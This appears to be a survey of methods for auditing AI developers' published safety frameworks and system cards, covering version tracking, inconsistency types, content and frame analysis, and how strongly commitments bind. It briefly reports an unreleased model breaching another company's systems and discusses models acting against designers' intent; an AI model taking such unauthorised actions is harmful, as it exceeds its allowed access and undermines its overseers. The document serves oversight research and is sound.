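# Textual methods for auditing the consistency of AI developers' safety frameworks

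## The documents and the three kinds of inconsistency

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release, and what the developer will do if it builds one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with such policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When the larger developers release a major new model, they also publish a report on how it fared against the policy. Textual auditing means systematically checking these documents for contradictions, unannounced revisions and wording vague enough that the developer need not act. It requires only the texts, not access to the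 company, so it can seldom establish whether a company did what it wrote.

### Frameworks, system cards and companion documents

The frameworks share a structure, which *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes as a capability threshold, an evaluation of whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence if it has. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026 and traced how individual promises changed.

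Meta's February 2025 framework has a short example of the if-then form. If Meta's evaluations show that a model would give significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, which Meta calls "high" risk, then "we will not release the frontier AI externally". This commitment is about as firm as any in these documents, but it covers only external release and does not quantify "significant".

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It records what the developer tested and did for that model at one point in time, whereas the framework covers all the developer's future models. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. These reports can exceed ninety pages, as Google's *Gemini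 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does. Its chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, on cyberattack and on manipulation each contain a threat model, an assessment against the framework's thresholds, a section on outside testing and a conclusion. The threshold assessments are the most useful part for an auditor, because they show how the developer applies a standard that it defined in another document.

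Companion documents are the other texts a developer publishes alongside its framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work, and a policy for employees who want to report breaches of the RSP. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also have compliance frameworks, written to satisfy new laws. Titles don't reliably indicate whether a document is a framework or a companion. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is its main safety policy, while OpenAI's document of the same name is a companion, which OpenAI (2026) describes as built on the Preparedness Framework.

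### Versions since September 2023

Seven of the twelve developers have issued more than one version. The dates below follow Zhu's list.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (Sept 2023), 2.0 (Oct 2024), 2.1 (Mar 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (Feb 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (Apr 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (Dec 2023), 2 (Apr 2025) |
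| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (Feb 2025), 3.0 (Sept 2025), 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (Feb 2025), 2 (Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; new title from Dec 2025 | two drafts (Feb 2025), then Aug 2025, Dec 2025, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (Feb 2025), Feb 2026 |
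| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024, 2.0 (July 2026) |

Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA each have a single version from February 2025, and Magic has one from July 2024.

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026), so the company's entry is up to date. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+* that version 3.1 was still Google DeepMind's newest on 23 September. The Gemini 4 Argon report of October is consistent with this, since it includes assessments against "tracked capability levels", a lower tier of warning thresholds that Google DeepMind introduced in version 3.1.

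On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, the highest the framework defines. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI found that another system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI said that its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

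Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the company's page on the April 2025 version. So OpenAI made its first Critical designation under a text it had already promised to replace. Version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November page on sandboxing, monitoring and incident disclosure, has neither the title nor the version number of a new edition.

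Different texts can share a version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered ones under the same label or at the same address. Most of the differences are trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. The exception is Meta's March 2025 replacement, which is still labelled 1.1 but no longer covers models that match the frontier without exceeding it. Meta's promise not to release a model is also now triggered by help towards "a threat scenario" rather than "a catastrophic outcome". People who cite "Meta 1.1" may therefore be referring to different promises.

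Zhu's remedy is to store each file with a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents, which changes whenever they do. Older texts can also be hard to get. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions on its site, and METR's *Published company policies* archives them too, but Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Two published statements by one developer may be inconsistent within a single document, between documents in force at the same time, or between successive versions of the same document. An auditor needs different evidence for each kind of inconsistency.

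Inconsistencies within a single document usually involve a strong promise in one place and an exception in another. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that reach the High or Critical threshold, but section 4.3 allows OpenAI to adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without such safeguards. The exception qualifies the rule without contradicting it, so anyone who quotes the rule alone will overstate what OpenAI promised. Outright mismatches also occur, and they can be harmless. Rijo noticed that the change log in version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework announces tracked capability levels, in the plural, for CBRN risk, but the body defines only one.

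Two Anthropic documents from November 2026 illustrate apparent inconsistency across documents of the same date. In an amendment to its prospectus for investors on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both can be true because the card concerns one model, while the prospectus concerns what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. That seems right, but readers can only reach that answer by asking exactly what the threshold applies to. Anthropic had already had to reword the threshold once, in April, when it explained that it meant a doubling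 of progress in AI capabilities as a whole and not of researchers' productivity.

Sometimes the developer discloses the mismatch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the Preparedness Framework, which applies alongside it, may define "catastrophic risk" differently.

Meta's promise also shows how a framework can change between versions. In 2025 the consequence of a "high" rating was "Do not release". In version 2, of April 2026, it became "Deploy with mitigations", provided the mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Developers reserve the right to revise their frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs living documents. A revision becomes a consistency problem when the developer's own account of it omits or misdescribes the change, because then the account and the text disagree. Meta avoided this problem by stating the change in its change log. Auditors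 can hold Anthropic to the promise it made on its policy page in April to log all further changes, both on that page and in a changelog inside the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

A gap between what a framework says and what its developer does is different from the other three kinds of inconsistency, and an auditor who conflates it with them will claim too much. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and argued that the delay had produced better evaluations.

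No one could have found any of this by reading version 1.0, because the company was late and the text itself contained no error. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in version 2.0, and a comparison of the two versions would flag that as a weaker promise. Only the company's own admission explains the reason for the change.

### Why the wording matters in law

Anthropic still describes the RSP as a voluntary framework, but California and the European Union now attach duties to documents of this kind and regulate how developers revise them.

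California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As Zhu summarises it, the Act requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of making a "material modification", to publish the modified text and a justification. In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the EU AI Act and applies to the companies that sign it. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

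The EU duty applies to every update, while the Californian duty applies only to "material" modifications, a term the Act does not define. If a developer changes "will" to "may" in one clause of a forty-page policy, the change is plainly material to that clause, but it is much less clear whether it is a material modification of the framework as a whole. The developer must initially decide that question. Zhu's test is narrower than the Act's because it applies to one promise at a time.

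Neither rule requires the developer to list each promise that changed, though Zhu thinks the law should. A developer can justify a change without saying what changed. For example, Microsoft's February 2026 changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had gone from a review at least every six months to one at least every twelve, which is the EU Code's minimum. The changelog gives the reason for the change, but readers have to compare the two versions to learn that the interval doubled.

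### Units, codebooks and agreement between coders

A reader looking for broken promises in a long corporate document will probably find some, even if a sympathetic reader finds none. Social scientists address this problem with content analysis, which turns text into counts using rules that a second person can apply.

The analyst first chooses a unit of analysis, or what to count. According to Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook Zhu follows, no other choice affects the outcome so much or is so hard to detect from the finished figures. Zhu's unit is the commitment. A sentence qualifies if the developer is its grammatical subject and it either contains a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may" or describes a practice in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests do not qualify. The choice of unit greatly affects the count. Zhu counted 392 material changes in eight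 revisions for which the developer had published some account, but the same changes make 170 units when grouped by document section. Percentages will differ depending on which of these totals is the base, though both are valid.

The codebook is the written set of rules for labelling each unit. Under Zhu's codebook, a change is material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the wording binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu files Meta's promise under the last of these. Meta loosened the consequence of an evaluation result by changing "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it also added a demand for strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack. When a commitment is both loosened and tightened in this way, the coder marks it as weakened and flags it as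 mixed. Another analyst could have chosen a different rule, but because this one is in writing, a critic can exclude the flagged cases and count again.

Applying the rules still requires judgement. In its replacement file of March 2025, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of one criterion for a catastrophic outcome, which turned a closed list into an open one. Zhu coded the edit as not material, but a lawyer might well disagree. Zhu also froze the final codebook only after a first pass through the documents had raised six questions about how to apply it. This is common practice, but it means that Zhu had already seen some of the data when settling the rules.

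Coder agreement is the check on all this. Two or more coders label the same units independently, and the analyst measures how often they match. Raw percentages flatter the result, because coders who mostly use one label will match often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned at random in the same proportions. Perfect agreement gives a value of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

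One of Zhu's checks shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Zhu took 249 rows of the coding sheet on which earlier codings had disagreed and had fresh instances of a language model label them again without seeing the existing codes. On whether a change was material, the new labels matched the old in 93% of rows, but alpha was only 0.43 because about 93% of the rows were material anyway. Two coders who each apply that label at random 93% of the time will disagree on roughly 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%, of rows. The actual disagreement was 7%, which gives an alpha of about 1 − 0.07/0.13, or 0.46, close to the reported figure. On all 710 rows of the sheet, where the labels vary more, three repeat runs of the coding had an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 on the same question.

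High agreement is evidence that different readers can apply a codebook in the same way, but not that the codebook captures what a regulator or a court would care about. Coders with similar habits can also agree because they make the same mistake. That is a reason for some caution here, because the coders in Zhu's reliability checks were all language models from Anthropic, whose policy is among the documents under study. No human has yet coded the material independently of Zhu, who has released the sample and instructions so that others can.

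## Discourse and frame analysis: what developers' language emphasises and leaves out

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework while its public writing draws attention to some risks and away from others. Researchers use discourse analysis and frame analysis to study which problems a text makes prominent, who it presents as responsible for them and which topics it leaves out. Most of these studies of AI developers focus more on blog posts, research papers and system cards than on the frameworks themselves.

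*The Field of Discourse Analysis* explains that the word "discourse" commonly means a pattern that people's language follows in one area of social life, such as medicine or politics. The linguist Norman Fairclough developed a "critical" form of discourse analysis, which links these patterns to power. His model has three levels: the wording of a text, the way people produce and read it, and the social conditions around it. If a system card calls a model's remaining risk "acceptable", an analyst would ask who accepts the risk, since the adjective leaves this out. The analyst would also note that the developer wrote the card about its own product, while competing with other developers and subject to new disclosure laws.

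The political scientist Maarten Hajer used British policy on acid rain to study how groups with different aims come to argue in the same terms. He defined a discourse coalition as a set of story lines, the actors who use them and the practices that conform to them (quoted in Powerbase's *Discourse coalition*). AI safety frameworks fit this idea fairly well. Their shared story line is the sequence of test, threshold and safeguard. METR described policies of this kind, and developers wrote them. In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) finds the same sequence in the commitments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. An analyst using Hajer's concept would look for people outside the coalition, such as those who want development to stop.

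### Entman's four functions, applied to one passage

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition of a frame. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame contains a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as morally wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

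Framing can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of participants chose a programme when it was described as saving 200 of them, but 22% chose the same programme when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes the main phrases from Anthropic's short account of the risks its RSP addresses. Anthropic describes large-scale devastation caused either by deliberate misuse, for instance by "terrorists or state actors to create bioweapons", or by models that act autonomously in ways "contrary to the intent of their designers".

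Under this framing, the problem is destruction on a very large scale, and it excludes harms that are individually small but common, such as biased decisions.

In this passage, the causes of harm are hostile outsiders and disobedient models. The developer appears only as the party whose intentions the model defeats. The passage does not list the decision to build or release the model as a cause, although neither kind of harm could happen without that decision.

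The moral judgement is mostly implicit. Calling people "terrorists" already condemns them. For autonomous models, the standard is the designers' intent, so the passage does not cover devastation caused by a model that does what its designers wanted.

The passage contains no remedy, but Entman says that a frame in a particular text may lack some of the four functions. The rest of the policy does contain a remedy, AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

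A policy on catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's, has to leave other risks out, and the developer may deal with those elsewhere. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls this narrow scope an important limitation but notes that OpenAI's Preparedness team worked alongside another team responsible for misuse of current products. An omission from one document is therefore evidence about that document's scope, and anyone claiming that the developer neglects a topic has to check its other policies too.

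Titles can carry frames too. FAS observes that the term "Responsible Scaling Policy" presupposes that developers will keep scaling up their models. One critic, in *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more apt name. Meta added "scaling" to its framework's title in April 2026, in the same revision that loosened its promise not to release high-risk models. The looser promise is a change of remedy in Entman's terms, and the new title suits it, but the title itself doesn't change what Meta has promised to do. The title is at most a hint, because Meta could have chosen it for many reasons.

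### OpenAI's vocabulary from 2015 to 2025

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) is the largest study of a single developer's language. It examines how OpenAI used "ethics", "safety", "alignment" and related words between December 2015 and July 2025. It covers 454 documents, of which 424 are articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website and 30 are publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote.

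The researchers combined three methods. First, they grouped keywords into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and totalled each concept by year. Second, they looked for themes they had not specified in advance, using software to cluster recurring two- and three-word phrases with similar meanings. They labelled these clusters by hand. Third, they read the articles that contained a form of "ethic" or had a safety tag, and recorded where and how the word appeared.

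"Ethics" and its variants appear in only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%. Eleven of those articles use the word once, and none uses it more than three times. The article with the most uses announces a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job at Uber had "ethics" in its title. By contrast, "safe" and its variants appear 687 times in 2024, and "risk" appears 386 times.

OpenAI's article tags show a similar gap. Of 52 Research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven use the word "ethics" in the body. The researchers also compared some current pages with Internet Archive copies and found one changed tag. OpenAI had moved *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post, from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". This is a sort of unannounced revision, though a tag does not commit the company to anything.

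The yearly figures are raw totals, and the study describes no adjustment for how much text OpenAI published each year. That matters because nearly every count will rise if a company simply writes more. The study's table of nine main keywords allows a rough check, by taking "safe" as a share of all nine:

| Year | Mentions of "safe" | Mentions of all nine keywords | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 192 | 63% |
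| 2022 | 64 | 195 | 33% |
| 2024 | 687 | 1,357 | 51% |

Between 2019 and 2024, the count for "safe" rose almost sixfold while its share fell, but between 2022 and 2024 both rose. The 2019 count is also unusual because it includes the name of Safety Gym, a set of training environments OpenAI released that year. So the table supports a rise in safety language after 2022, but probably a much smaller one than the raw totals suggest. Mentions per thousand words would be a better measure, and someone could calculate it with the code the researchers have released.

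The rarity of "ethics" is a more reliable finding, because comparing two words within one year requires no adjustment for volume. However, the yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, while the manual reading implies at least 21 mentions. The row may count articles, or it may leave out variants such as "ethical". Even if the seven counted for 2024 were articles with three mentions each, "safe" would still be more than thirty times as common.

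Length also affects the comparison between web articles and research publications. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of "ethic" in 31 of the 180 publications they checked (17.2%) and kept 30 of those for close reading. They suggest that academic readers expect some reference to ethics and the general public does not. That may be right, but a long paper is also much more likely than a short post to include any given word at least once. Of the three publications with the most mentions, OpenAI wrote two with outside authors. This is better evidence that audience has an effect, though the sample is very small.

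Counting also misses changes in meaning. "Policy" appears a similar number of times in the web articles of 2017 (143) and 2024 (122), but OpenAI used it differently. In 2017 it mostly had its technical sense in reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. By 2024 it appeared in phrases such as "usage policy". The phrase analysis revealed this difference, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

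*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports the total word count as well as the number of keyword matches. Aaronson and Moreno searched technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for words associated with responsible AI and found 391 mentions in about 97,900 words. That is 0.4%, although the paper prints it as .004%. "Safety" and "safe" account for 184 of the mentions, while "human rights" and "public interest" have none. But the software counted "responsiveness" under "responsible" and "account" under "accountability", and knowing the total word count doesn't correct for matches like these, where the word means something else.

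Entman argued in 1993 that coders who count terms as if all were equally influential can misrepresent what most of the audience takes from a text. In a safety framework, one sentence that rules out a release may matter more than fifty mentions of safety in blog posts.

None of these findings is a contradiction. OpenAI could write "safety" a hundred times for every "ethics" without making two conflicting statements. To contradict itself on ethics, the company would have to promise something, such as a published review for each model, and then publish a statement incompatible with that promise.

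### The ethics-washing argument

Wilfley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their counts, namely that OpenAI engages in "ethics-washing", critics' term for treating ethics as an asset for a company's reputation and not as a constraint on what it does. They assume that a leading developer's vocabulary influences whose expertise is valued. In their account, OpenAI absorbed ethics into "safety" and "alignment", terms that favour technical and compliance staff over social scientists and affected communities. They argue that this language sounds reassuring to the public but leaves out questions of justice.

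The counts support the claim about vocabulary, but they can't show who gained or lost influence inside OpenAI, or whether any product decision changed. The study relies mainly on earlier work, including Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for its account of the company's conduct. The researchers recommend further study of how such statements correspond to technical practice.

The charge of ethics-washing also has a logical problem. Ethics-washing usually means that a company talks about ethics a great deal and does little, but OpenAI hardly mentioned ethics. If both frequent and rare use of the word count as evidence of washing, word counts cannot test the charge. One plausible reply is that talking about "safety" now helps a company's reputation as talking about "ethics" once did. A critic would then need to show, by examining the thresholds and promises in the Preparedness Framework, that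 OpenAI's safety language doesn't constrain the company.

### Interpretive readings of system cards and public statements

De and colleagues took a more interpretive approach in a peer-reviewed paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 25 documents from each company. Most of these documents are announcements or opinion pieces, so the study is about how the companies talk about safety in general and covers their frameworks only incidentally.

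Their most useful finding for an auditor is that all three companies write at length about responsibility for preventing harm but are much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm once it has happened. The companies divide responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society. On accountability, Google, for example, refers to "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" but does not specify who would face consequences. An auditor can check a framework for a clause that names the accountable person or body.

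De and colleagues also examined metaphors, such as Anthropic's comparison of AI evaluation with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. They argue that such comparisons make AI seem dangerous but manageable, and add to the authority of the companies that manage it. Another reader could take the same comparison as a case for outside regulation, since governments license reactors and certify aircraft. Researchers would have to ask readers to find out which interpretation most of them adopt, because, as Entman points out, finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influences the audience.

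De and colleagues are less convincing where they treat a difference of tone as a tension. Anthropic welcomes collaboration "from across the AI ecosystem" and also wants regulation to be "as surgical as possible", which they take as an example of how participatory language can coexist with efforts to limit oversight. It can, but a company may sincerely want both outside help and narrow rules.

Research on system cards is thinner. In the doctoral dissertation *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, Cyrek (2026) analysed the themes of cards from 2023 to 2025 and found that developers had converged on a vocabulary that prioritises catastrophic harm and omits broader effects such as the erosion of critical thinking. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that safety work overlooks deskilling and addiction. In a 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Avila concluded that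 OpenAI emphasised future existential threats in ways that could obscure present harms.

These readings all find some everyday harms missing, but they do not show that developers ignore everyday harm altogether. *Brainrot* also found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main safety concern in generative AI from the beginning. A study of catastrophic-risk chapters will find less about such topics than a study of everything a company publishes, so which harms appear to be missing depends partly on the documents chosen.

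Saman Samadi's close readings, published on a personal website in June 2026, deal more directly with how documents fit together. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the developers' frameworks. Samadi describes a recurring sequence in which the developer condenses test results into a label or score, ties the label to its framework, adds selected tables and caveats, and presents the release as acceptable under stated conditions.

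When a system card condenses test results into one label, readers may remember the label and forget the tests and threshold behind it. In GPT-4o's system card, for example, OpenAI rated the model "medium" risk overall because it scored medium for persuasion, a category that OpenAI later stopped tracking, and lower in the others. Samadi prefers the card for Claude 4, where an outsider can see how uncertainty led to a decision. In that card, Anthropic stated that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability in CBRN weapons and had applied stricter safeguards for that reason.

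These judgements depend on whether an outside reader can reconstruct the links between a model's measured ability, the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. An auditor could turn this sensible standard into a checklist, but Samadi's articles rest on one person's reading and give no scoring rules that someone else could apply. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* supports part of this concern. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, and noted that this was common across the industry.

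### How much depends on the analyst

Any claim that a document omits something depends on a view of what it should include. De and colleagues adopt a definition of safety that covers inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability. A company that writes only about preventing disasters has left out much of the subject under that definition, but nothing under a narrower one. Analysts can therefore disagree about what the same documents omit because they disagree about what "safety" ought to mean.

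Defenders of these methods reply that a written codebook and a second reader limit the influence of the analyst's preferences. In the study by De and colleagues, two researchers independently coded five documents per company, revised the codebook together and repeated the process twice. One of them then coded the full set. The team also published the codebook and the documents. Wilfley and colleagues had at least two researchers review ambiguous cases.

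This answers part of the objection, but neither paper reports coder agreement, and a co-author who applies the same codebook also adopts its definition of safety. A reading by a sceptic or someone from industry would be a harder test.

Another safeguard is to measure omissions against a list that the analyst did not write for the study. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a general catalogue of AI risks, and finds that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of them. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving out the rest, but anyone can compare the framework with the repository to see which risks are missing.

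### Automated discourse analysis

Language models can now produce a discourse analysis of a long document in minutes, but their instructions can strongly affect the interpretation. In January 2026, for example, one personal website published two analyses of the Claude 4 system card, produced about twenty minutes apart by the same Google model with the same settings. The prompt for *System Card* (2026) drew on theories of metaphor, explanation and accountability. The prompt for *Deconstruct* (2026) asked the model to decide whether anything in the text would remain without its metaphors, and the model concluded that the "bliss" Anthropic described in Claude existed only in the metaphor. For the site's analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the prompt invoked the Marxist philosophers Adorno, Marcuse and Lukács and told the model to "unmask" power relations, which made it very likely to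 find some. The site warns readers to treat the output as interpretation.

*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) advises researchers who use a language model to read its system card and record the model's known weaknesses. This advice is slightly circular when auditing developers' own documents, because an auditor who uses Google's model to study Anthropic's system card would first have to rely on Google's card.

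Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026), in *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, offer a more disciplined method, which they tested on disaster policy from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It is meant to detect policies that promise public participation in one passage but keep control with officials in another. Usually one passage narrows the other without openly contradicting it, for example by turning a shared decision into a duty to inform the public.

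The system uses a language model to extract arguments from the text. Word lists and grammatical patterns then label each argument "deliberative" if it concerns participation and shared decisions, or "managerial" if it concerns compliance and official authority. The system also records who acts and what kind of verb describes the action, using the language model when the actor is unclear. Fixed rules then compare pairs of arguments. They mark an "agenda shift" when the whole community makes a decision in one passage but a single agency acts alone in another, and "agency reduction" when the public decides in one passage but officials only "educate" or "inform" it in another. Other rules identify passages that support one another. Finally, the system scores each argument from its wording and adjusts the score for the arguments that support or attack it.

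Two researchers annotated 100 document sections using a codebook based on Fairclough's work, and identified 1,279 arguments and 7,215 relations between them. The system assigned the right frame to 86% of the arguments. Its other results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses items or adds false ones. It scored 0.91 for extracting arguments and 0.73 for detecting that two arguments were related, but only 0.58 when it also had to name the exact relation. When a language model paired the arguments without the fixed rules, its scores were 0.30 to 0.38 lower.

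That gap is less impressive than it looks. The annotators' codebook and the system's rules come from the same set of categories, so a high score means that the rules reproduce the codebook. The language model was given only short definitions, without the frame labels or other features that the rules use. The 86% is also for a choice between two options and isn't corrected for chance. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva report no coder agreement, arguing that a single figure for such a complex task would obscure more than it revealed, but they could have reported one for each layer of the coding.

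An auditor could adapt the method to AI developers. For example, in OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A rule could pair each passage about advice or outside review with the passage on who decides. The word lists would need rewriting, and accuracy would probably fall at first. The researchers had refined the original rules on American documents, and the rules scored 0.65 for exact relations in the United States and 0.53 in Britain. A human would also have to read every match, because the conflict rules, as described in the paper, match contrasting actors and verbs without requiring both passages to concern the same decision.

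Vasileiou and Derendiaeva warn that authors could use such a system to rewrite a policy until it scores well, without changing who has control. A developer that knew a regulator was counting participatory verbs could easily add them.

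## Close reading of how strongly a framework binds its author

Close reading means working out, sentence by sentence, what the developer would have to do to break each one. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that models at the High threshold "must" have safeguards, and that the company's safety advisers "may" seek an outside expert's opinion. Counting the word "safety" would not reveal the difference between those two verbs.

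### The obligation ladder

Zhu ranks wording by how strongly it binds, using an obligation ladder with four rungs. The top rung contains "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense descriptions of practice. The second contains "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the bottom "recommend" and "encourage".

Zhu ranks the present tense as the most binding because policy documents conventionally use it for standing commitments. This is the least obvious choice in the ranking, since "We do not deploy" could describe OpenAI's current habits, which the company could change without breaking a promise. Zhu's reading seems right for OpenAI, though, which refers to "meeting our commitments" in the same list of practices.

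The ladder follows a rule in *Reading Law* (2012), Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's handbook on legal interpretation, that mandatory words impose a duty and permissive words grant discretion. "Shall" is the traditional mandatory word. Zhu's codebook treats it as a sign of a commitment but doesn't give it a rung. Most lawyers would put it beside "must", though the US Supreme Court noted in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995) that legal writers sometimes use it to mean "should", "will" or even "may".

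Scalia and Garner also presume that "include" introduces an incomplete list. Zhu reasons that such a list still guarantees every item on it, unlike a list after "for example", which guarantees none. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI states that public disclosures "will include" the scope of testing, the capability evaluations and the reasoning behind a decision to deploy. OpenAI would break this commitment if it left out the reasoning altogether. But it may also redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Because "such as" introduces only examples, OpenAI could redact for other reasons.

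OpenAI often uses "should" and "can", which are on none of Zhu's rungs. Other phrases mislead a reader who looks only at the verb. For instance, the safety advisers "will strive to" keep their recommendations from being disruptive. "Will" is on the top rung, but the full phrase commits the advisers only to trying.

### Hedges in the verb and in the standard

The linguist George Lakoff popularised the term "hedge" in 1972 for words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Ten years later, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk studied how hospital doctors talk to each other and distinguished two kinds of hedge. A doctor who says "I think the dose is 20 milligrams" is less committed to the claim, while one who says "the dose is about 20 milligrams" makes the claim itself less exact. A developer's promise can be weak in similar ways, through its verb or the standard it promises to meet.

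Version 2 has a clear example of a hedged verb. OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without having published a new version. It would have broken a promise if it had written "will" instead of "expect".

A hedged standard is harder to notice than a hedged verb. OpenAI states that it does not deploy models at the High threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". The verb has no hedge, but "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the sentence rules out nothing definite until OpenAI does so.

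In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2, OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" for the meaning of this phrase. Under the framework's procedure, OpenAI identifies a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it should reach. The advisers then consider the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. But OpenAI doesn't specify how low the remaining risk has to be, or how confident the advisers must be. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought version 2 was clearly better than its predecessor, but that its sections on safeguards generally omitted the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

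One defence is that nobody can reliably measure the remaining probability of a catastrophe, so a published figure would be false precision. OpenAI could still have named tests that every safeguard must pass. It lists possible tests in an appendix, such as attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, but tells readers not to treat the list as a definitive checklist.

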